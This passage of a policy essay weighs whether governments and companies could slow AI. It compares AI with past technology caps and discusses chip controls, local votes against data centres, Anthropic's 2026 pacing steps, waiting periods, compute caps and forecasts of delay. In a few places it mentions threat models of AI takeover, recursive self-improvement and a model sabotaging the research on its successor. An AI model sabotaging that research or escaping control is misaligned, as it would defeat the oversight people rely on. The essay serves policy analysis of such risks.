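| Human cloning | IVF, donors | Slow, for very few | A few families | Low unless someone tests the child | Every country with able clinics | Clinics abroad | One child at a time | Too unsafe to tell |
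| Heritable editing | Embryo screening | Slow, for few | A few couples | Low unless someone tests the child | Every country with able clinics | Clinics abroad | One child, then descendants | Too unsafe to tell |
| Nuclear power | Coal, gas, imported power | Large, after years of building | Utilities and their customers | Obvious | One country | Imported electricity | One reactor can cause a disaster | Yes, in Italy |
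| AI | People or older software for many tasks, perhaps nothing for the best systems | Disputed | Developers, users, armies | Data centres obvious, copies hidden | Every state able to build it | Copied models, foreign services | Grows with use, but one system might be enough | No |
| **Shared by the lasting caps?** | **Yes** | No | No | **Yes** | **Yes: one country or bloc was enough** | In two of three | No | |

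All six older technologies had a close substitute, so the table can't show how much substitutes matter. The evidence that they matter comes from technologies without one, such as British textile machines and strong encryption, where the bans failed. The table does show that each lasting cap needed only one country or bloc to agree and was easy for inspectors to check. Leakage through imports even helped two of the caps last.

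### Substitutes for AI

Workers or older software can do much of what AI does today, usually at a higher price. Barnett and colleagues think this will stop being true. They expect AI to raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so that any country that abstains from it quickly falls far behind.

Soares and Yudkowsky want to stop the development of more capable AI, but they say on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that this need not take away today's chatbots or self-driving cars. They would also make exceptions for medical AI under adequate oversight. In effect, existing AI would be the substitute for more capable systems. That might satisfy most consumers, who were not asking for superintelligence, but it is less likely to satisfy generals who suspect that another country is still developing it.

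AI also differs from modified crops in that consumers notice its benefits. Shoppers saw no benefit from insect-resistant maize, whereas more than a billion people use AI and would notice if it disappeared. People can still oppose the industry behind a technology they use. In an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

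### Does AI spread slowly of its own accord?

Restraint is easier when the payoff comes slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in 2025 that AI's payoff will come slowly. They divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies build products on them, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adapt. They argue that better models speed up only the early stages, and that even an AI that improves its own design can't make hospitals, courts and firms change faster.

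Their slogan is "deployment is not diffusion", where deployment means making a product available. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults had used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He expected the transformation to take decades.

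We can check this against the more recent survey figures below, from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which both use the same national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64.

| Measure | Mid-2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
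| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it helps | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saves, by workers' own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The share of work hours assisted by AI grew by about 28% a year. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will reach 50% in about ten years and 90% in about nineteen. So far the data fit Narayanan's forecast fairly well. But the ceiling of an S-curve is very hard to estimate from early data, and adoption could speed up if the models keep improving.

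Other measures also show wide but shallow use. Only about a quarter of AI users use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. The St. Louis Fed economists found that at least half of workers use AI in 40% of occupations, but for fewer than 3% of tasks.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* takes the opposite view, that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this counted curious people trying a free website, and that the next 100 million took about a year. Their objection was fair in 2025, but a billion users are too many to dismiss as curious early adopters.

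AI use is also well above the national average in the occupations that matter most for AI development. About 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI at work, compared with under 8% of receptionists. Coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of their release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whereas medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training. Practical obstacles therefore explain some of the slow adoption. Based on a standard measure of which jobs AI could help with, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use it, but only 16.8% do. The St. Louis Fed economists think privacy rules and the consequences of errors hold back AI use in this kind of work.

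Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Some of their opponents think very capable systems would remove the obstacles to their own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the current evidence mixed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country that restricted AI for five years would lose little, so the restriction would be easier to keep but also less urgent.

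### Chips are easy to find, but copies are not

The strongest reason to think governments could restrain AI is that training the most capable systems takes a great many advanced chips, whereas embryo editing needs only a small laboratory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips sit in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city, and few people own comparable ones.

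People who want to control AI through its chips often compare them to enriched uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several recommend controlling chips because inspectors can count hardware, whereas software is hard to monitor. One of the reviewed authors, Mauricio Baker, thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear arms control if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

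Girish Sastry and his co-authors favour controlling chips, but they acknowledge that the comparison with uranium fails in two places. Chips emit no radiation, so a hidden stock of them is harder to detect than a stock of uranium. Training a model also produces a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who obtains it can copy almost for free. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. Someone who steals the design of a nuclear bomb, by contrast, still needs the uranium.

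Control over chips may also weaken with time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how fast better methods halve the computing needed for a given result, one of 16 months and one of 9. At those rates, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two and a half to four and a half years. Secrecy may not protect a lead for long either. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got the secrets of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, despite its extraordinary security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of a long lead over their rivals.

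These objections apply to models that already exist or that many groups could soon afford to train. They are much weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, because nobody can copy a model until someone has trained it.

### When one system is enough

Europe's refusal of modified crops worked for Europeans who disliked them, regardless of what farmers in Iowa grew. Most of the harms that people blame on AI, such as fraud and lost jobs, also grow with its use, so a country can reduce its own share by restricting use at home. But if a single system far more capable than people escaped its developers' control, which is the harm that alignment researchers fear most, a country that had banned such systems would suffer along with everyone else.

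Narayanan and Kapoor reject this. They think AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, not when developers build it, so limits should apply to its use. They also think that AI systems can be controlled without being aligned, and that doing so is not especially hard. If they are right, national restrictions like those on crops could handle AI; otherwise, every state able to build such a system has to hold back.

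Only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, can currently train the most capable models, so an agreement would need few parties. But those two states are rivals, and the nuclear precedent for agreement between rivals is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. Hatz reports two explanations of its failure. One is the early Cold War, secrecy and domestic politics. The other, from Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, is that the Soviet Union thought the plan would lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. They doubt the major powers will reach a similar agreement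 on AI until they agree on what they would gain from restraint.

Many of the reviewed works add that people agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and that nothing comparable has happened with AI. A visible accident might change that, as Chernobyl changed Italian opinion about reactors.

Hatz thinks the analogy still has value despite these differences. It is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and the Baruch Plan at least shows that governments will consider drastic proposals when they are frightened enough.

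### What refusals of AI have achieved so far

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and Italians lost access. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to make them. It lifted the block on 28 April (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, let Europeans keep their chats out of its training data, and provided a way to request deletion of inaccurate information (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*).

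The block lasted four weeks and, unlike most of the biologists' pauses, had a clear exit condition. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italians quickly turned to tools for getting round internet restrictions, such as virtual private networks and Tor. They also compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50% less likely to publish a new version of a program on the first two working days of the block, and then recovered. This was the only one of eight comparisons to show a significant effect, so some of it may be chance. Either way, the block caused at most a few days' disruption.

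In November 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches of privacy law. A court in Rome cancelled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court held that the Garante had lost its authority over the case in February 2024, when Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base. Companies that can choose their regulator in this way can easily avoid a stricter one without leaving the EU.

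Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned, among other things, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, inferring the emotions of workers or pupils except for medical or safety reasons, and building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The bans probably cost the industry little, because European governments had shown hardly any interest in social scoring and several privacy regulators had already fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI under older laws. The Act also exempts most research and testing before release.

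Two American states restricted AI therapy in 2025. Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy and allowed licensed therapists to use AI only for supporting work, with fines of up to $10,000. Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. At least one therapy app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois. But people there could still discuss their problems with ChatGPT, because the law covers services sold as therapy, not general chatbots. The laws may have limited AI therapy products without much reducing the use of AI for the same purpose.

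Opposition to data centres is the most popular refusal so far. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures about them were on the ballot in ten states, by CNBC's count, which Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports. Voters took the restrictive side in all but one. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes what they decided:

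- Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five places, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres entirely, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Large AI sites use hundreds.
- In Illinois, voters in seven contests backed halts or restrictions or rejected proposals in favour of data centres. Some of these votes were only advisory.
- One Wisconsin community will now hold a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million.
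- Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Its voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

It is too early to know how much construction these votes will prevent. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, and a developer refused by one town can try another. A statewide halt would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, now governor-elect of Texas, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Companies could still build in other states or abroad, but moving takes time, and many of the best sites have a power supply that is hard to find elsewhere.

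### Uses that could go the way of modified crops

A use of AI is a good candidate for a lasting cap if a person can do the same job at an affordable price, buyers can tell whether a person or an AI did it, and a profession or regulator already controls who may do it. Therapy fits these conditions well, as do sentencing criminals, teaching small children and identifying faces in public places. In publishing and film, enough customers may also refuse AI-made work to keep it out of part of the market, at least where the law requires a label.

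Customers have much less say over AI they don't see. Insurers and banks don't label their software or accounts as made with AI, just as pork isn't labeled when the pig ate genetically modified soy. If European experience with these crops is a guide, people could refuse AI in medical consultations and still depend on it in almost everything they buy.

Caps of this kind would hardly affect the systems that worry alignment researchers. Those researchers fear very capable general systems that work for long periods with little supervision, perhaps inside the company that built them and perhaps on designing their successors. Nobody outside the company buys that work, so no customer can refuse it and it needs no professional licence. A country could ban AI therapists, judges and teachers without slowing the development of such a system, unless the lost sales left its developer short of money.

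Data centres are different because companies need them to train any large model, whatever its use. But most voters who oppose them object to the electricity and water they use, the noise and the loss of land. A company that built its own power station, recycled its water and installed quieter cooling could meet most of these objections without making its AI any safer.

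## What limits on AI deployment would do to the pace of AI

A government that wanted to slow AI could forbid companies to release a new model to the public, to use it themselves, or to train it at all. Most existing restrictions cover only what the public can buy or use. These probably do the least to slow the development of more capable systems, at least for a year or two, because much of the work that leads to the next model happens inside the companies. In 2026 some companies began to restrain that internal work too, and forecasters have estimated how much delay this would cause.

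### What public release adds to development

AI companies pay for chips and researchers with revenue from sales and money from investors who expect future sales. A company that could no longer release models would lose that income but keep its chips, so its development would slow later, when it could not afford the next data centre. Reactor builders lost practice at building as well as money when orders stopped, whereas an AI company would mainly lose money.

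*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of how an AI company might use its computing power. Larsen and Dean both belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes ways to slow it. In their example, 64% goes to research to make models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to filters that check for misuse and 4% to other research, such as safety. Customers also supply data, but only about 2% of their use feeds back into training.

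That small share could still matter if nothing else can replace it. Tom Reed argues, according to ronbodkin's LessWrong post *AI Takeoff* (2026), that in most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, a ban on release would hold back AI doctors and lawyers more than AI programmers, because a company can learn from its own engineers. Programming skill is also especially useful for AI research.

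A ban on release could even speed up research at first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt for the speed of progress in AI software:

progress = k × L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, C is the computing power available for research, and k is a constant. Suppose the company in Larsen and Dean's example had to stop serving customers, and gave its researchers the chips it had used to serve them and run the filters. The researchers' share of its computing power would rise from 64% to 87%, and progress would speed up by about 15% until the lost sales began to hurt the company.

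Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose nearly the opposite of a release ban. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

### AI that does AI research

A company can use a model for research without releasing it. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic had estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. Writing code is only part of the work, and the 26% estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

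*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an attempt by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to measure the pace of AI development. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

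The estimate is rough. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Tadepalli thinks AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power, and he counts the effect of that power separately. In his formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, doubling computing power alone by 37%, and doubling both doubles the pace.

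If METR is right, limits on using new models for research would slow AI a lot, but if Tadepalli is right, limits on computing power for research would slow it more.

### What governments and companies held back in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers probably waited only a month or so longer for a new model. A developer can also still learn from a model it decides not to sell.

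In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that competition put every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone:

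- It has paused general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve.
- It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.
- For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

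Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait longer before using a new model this way, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without people understanding or steering the process. But he calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

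Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that shareholders expected the delay to cost much.

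### How much time these steps buy

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

If all AI progress stopped for six weeks, the best models would end up about 0.4 of a doubling behind where they would otherwise have been, at 27 hours instead of 35. A 90-day stop would leave them about 0.8 of a doubling behind, at 27 hours instead of 48, and a one-year stop would leave them 3.3 doublings behind, at 27 hours instead of about 270.

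Anthropic has not stopped everything, so its delays are shorter. The AI Futures Project has used a model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate the effect of several restrictions. The first three rows below come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
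| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all office work |
| Cap of 15% on the computing power used to make models more capable | About a year to very rapid self-improvement |

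In the model, AI first takes over writing code and then gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models. A six-week delay to one pretraining run hardly interrupts this loop, because researchers keep running experiments and improving the models they already have. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

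A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because slower research also makes later models arrive later. But it is much shorter than all the waits combined, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

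The cap on computing power has the largest effect because it restricts all the research. In Tadepalli's formula, cutting research's share of computing power from 64% to 15% would slow progress to about 52% of its former speed if labour stayed the same. But AI systems doing research run on the same chips, and if labour fell in proportion too, progress would slow to about 23%.

The exact dates are unreliable. ronbodkin changed one assumption in the AI Futures model, so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether an experimental result has real value. This moved the projected arrival of AI able to do nearly all office work from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month difference is several times the effect of a 90-day wait. Both versions also assume that computing power grows by about 180% a year whatever happens, so neither can show the effect of a ban on release that cut off the money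 for chips.

### Checking that companies comply

Outsiders can easily see whether a company has released a model, but not which model its researchers are using. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a waiting period needs independent auditors to check how a company uses its chips. Otherwise the company could do the forbidden research on chips that nobody monitors.

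annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to start the clock. A company would send an auditor a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period had passed, though it could continue training it. In an emergency the auditor could allow earlier use.

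Auditors of a cap on research would also have to decide what counts as making models more capable. Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define this precisely, because much safety work also makes models more useful. Lifland and colleagues would avoid part of the problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with few exceptions. A company would have little reason to pass off capability work as safety research if its rivals could read it.

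Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly favour a cap over a waiting period and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting benefits, such as delaying when a model could sabotage the research that shapes its successor.

### How governments could lose the ability to slow AI

Governments that are content with short delays now may want a long one later. Peter Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* whether they could still impose it then. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.

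Peter Barnett imagines an agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computing power. States would gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and inspect each other. They would also restrict research that makes it possible to train dangerous models with less computing power. People could keep using existing models.

He then lists 15 ways governments could lose this option. States might fail to find all the chips, especially smuggled ones and those in secret military sites. Developers might learn to spread one training run across many small clusters. Companies might gain enough influence to block restrictions, or a rival state might refuse inspections. He thinks governments could reverse some of these changes, including the last two. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: steady progress in training methods, a new kind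 of AI that needs much less computing power, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that acts on its own.

Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch very small clusters too, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few chips. Deleting the model would not reassure other states, because nobody could prove that no copies remained.

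Better training methods weaken the limit even if nobody breaks it. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a faster decline than Erdil and Besiroglu cited. The table shows what this would mean for a training run that needs 100,000 chips today, if the rate stayed constant.

| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
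| Threefold | 33,000 chips | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| Tenfold | 10,000 chips | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sixtyfold | 1,700 chips | 28 | Less than one |

The fastest rate seems unlikely to last three years. But at a tenfold fall, even a rule covering every cluster of 1,000 chips or more would stop catching such a run after about two years. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel keep lowering the limit. That would work for a while, but inspectors would have to check more and smaller clusters each time the limit fell. Peter Barnett concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to cover some research as well.

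Limits on public use may make AI easier to restrict later, even if they do little to slow development. Peter Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the changes that are difficult to reverse, and thinks it would also give AI companies more influence. A country that used AI in every hospital and school would find it much harder to restrict. But people who encounter AI every day may come to resent it, as the votes against data centres suggest.

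Peter Barnett doubts that anyone could tell when governments had passed the point of no return, so he wants them to prepare early. Critics could object that this argument would justify tighter rules at any time. The argument is more persuasive for cheap preparations, such as a register of chips, than for an immediate halt.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

A slowdown is worth more if people learn about a technology's dangers as time passes than if they can learn only by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model with both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and cannot scale it back down. The company cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success.

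Suppose, for example, that a technology has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it brings society 10 units of benefit a year for two years. If it is bad, it does 30 units of harm a year, of which the company bears only 10. A year's trial at a tenth of full scale reveals which it is. If it is bad, the company doesn't expand it, but can't remove what it has already deployed.

| Choice | Expected value to society | Expected value to the company |
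|---|---|---|
| Full size at once | 4 | 12 |
| A tenth for a year, then full size if it is good | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Nothing for a year, then full size without having learned anything | 2 | 6 |

The company would deploy at full size immediately, although a small trial would be better for society. Waiting without learning is the worst choice for both. But if a year of waiting were enough to reveal the answer, waiting would be best for society, with an expected value of 8.

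An adaptive speed limit is a ceiling on how far a technology may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the regulator does not know what the company knows or wants, this rule gives society the best protection in the worst case. It is also the only rule with that protection that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, which is relevant to Bostrom's fear that officials would keep extending a pause.

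The result also holds when people can make a technology safer over time, which is the usual reason for slowing AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that safety work gets no easier, and may get harder, as the technology grows. This assumption strengthens the case for keeping the technology small while that work continues.

Amodei's waiting period is a crude speed limit, because its length is the same regardless of a model's test results, unless the agency in charge extends it. The theory does not specify how long the wait should be. It also assumes a single company that the regulator can observe, so it leaves out the main practical objection to slowing AI.

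### Would rivals catch up?

If one company or country slows down, its rivals may not. Amodei thinks a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, partly because job applicants value them, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety standards it promotes are still far too low.

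A law covering every American company would remove the problem within the United States but not the competition with China. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, and may steal American methods. Both would help them less if American models improved more slowly.

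Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power does more of the work of researchers, so the country with more chips can speed up again more quickly. Parrack considers several threats to this advantage, including that China might pool its chips while American companies compete with each other, and that American export controls on chips might fail. If four American companies shared their country's chips equally, each would still have more than twice as many as a Chinese programme that pooled everything. The argument gets weaker the longer the slowdown lasts, since China would have more time to build its own chips.

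The United States could probably wait a few weeks or months without losing its lead over China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement to be necessary. He would have the United States pause research first, to show China that its offer of an agreement was serious. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

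### Would unused computing power build up?

During a ban on large training runs, companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods, then jump ahead when the ban ended. People who work on AI call this an overhang. If computing power grew to 2.8 times its earlier level during a one-year ban and methods became three times as efficient, the first training run afterward could be equivalent to one with about eight times the computing power of the last run before the ban.

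The jump would leave AI no further ahead than it would have been without the ban, and probably less far, since researchers learn a good deal from each large run. But people would have had no chance to study the models that would have come in between. That is a good reason to end a halt gradually, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule would by raising the ceiling in steps.

What is restricted also matters. annawang proposes delaying the use of new models rather than their training, partly to avoid an overhang. A cap on research computing power would create an overhang, because a company that raised research from 15% back to 64% of its computing power could give its researchers four times as many chips almost overnight.

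### Does safety research need the newest models?

Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, so researchers limited to older ones could miss it. New models may also be better at safety research. A long halt on training would therefore slow safety research as well as capabilities.

This objection is much weaker against a waiting period, because Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to research on making models more capable. Safety researchers can use the new model from the first day. Lifland and colleagues would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, and that rule could exempt safety work too.

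Lifland is sceptical of the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research, and calls the plans nebulous. If a model is not trustworthy, people have to check its safety work, and the checking may take as long as the research.

### What alignment researchers could do with the time

A team could test a new model in 14 days but would have little time to fix what it found. With 60 to 90 days, it might find a fault, retrain the model and test it again. annawang warns that some problems are hard to find quickly, such as those that appear when a model runs for a long time, uses memory or works alongside many copies of itself. annawang also thinks the wait may have to grow as models improve. With a year or more, researchers could try to develop methods that do not exist yet, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

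If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, as Bostrom assumes, then a delay of 2–3 days would cut a 20% risk of catastrophe to about 19.97%, five months would cut it to 18.2%, and a year to 16%. These figures are rough, because nobody knows the true rate, and it surely depends on how many people and chips work on the problem.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. This delays no new capability and reduces the risk almost as much as the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how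 quickly computing power produces safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. If the figures are even roughly right, companies could greatly reduce the risk by giving more computing power to safety research, with or without a delay in capabilities.

The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic. Larsen and Dean think the extra year their cap would provide is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it mainly to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement.
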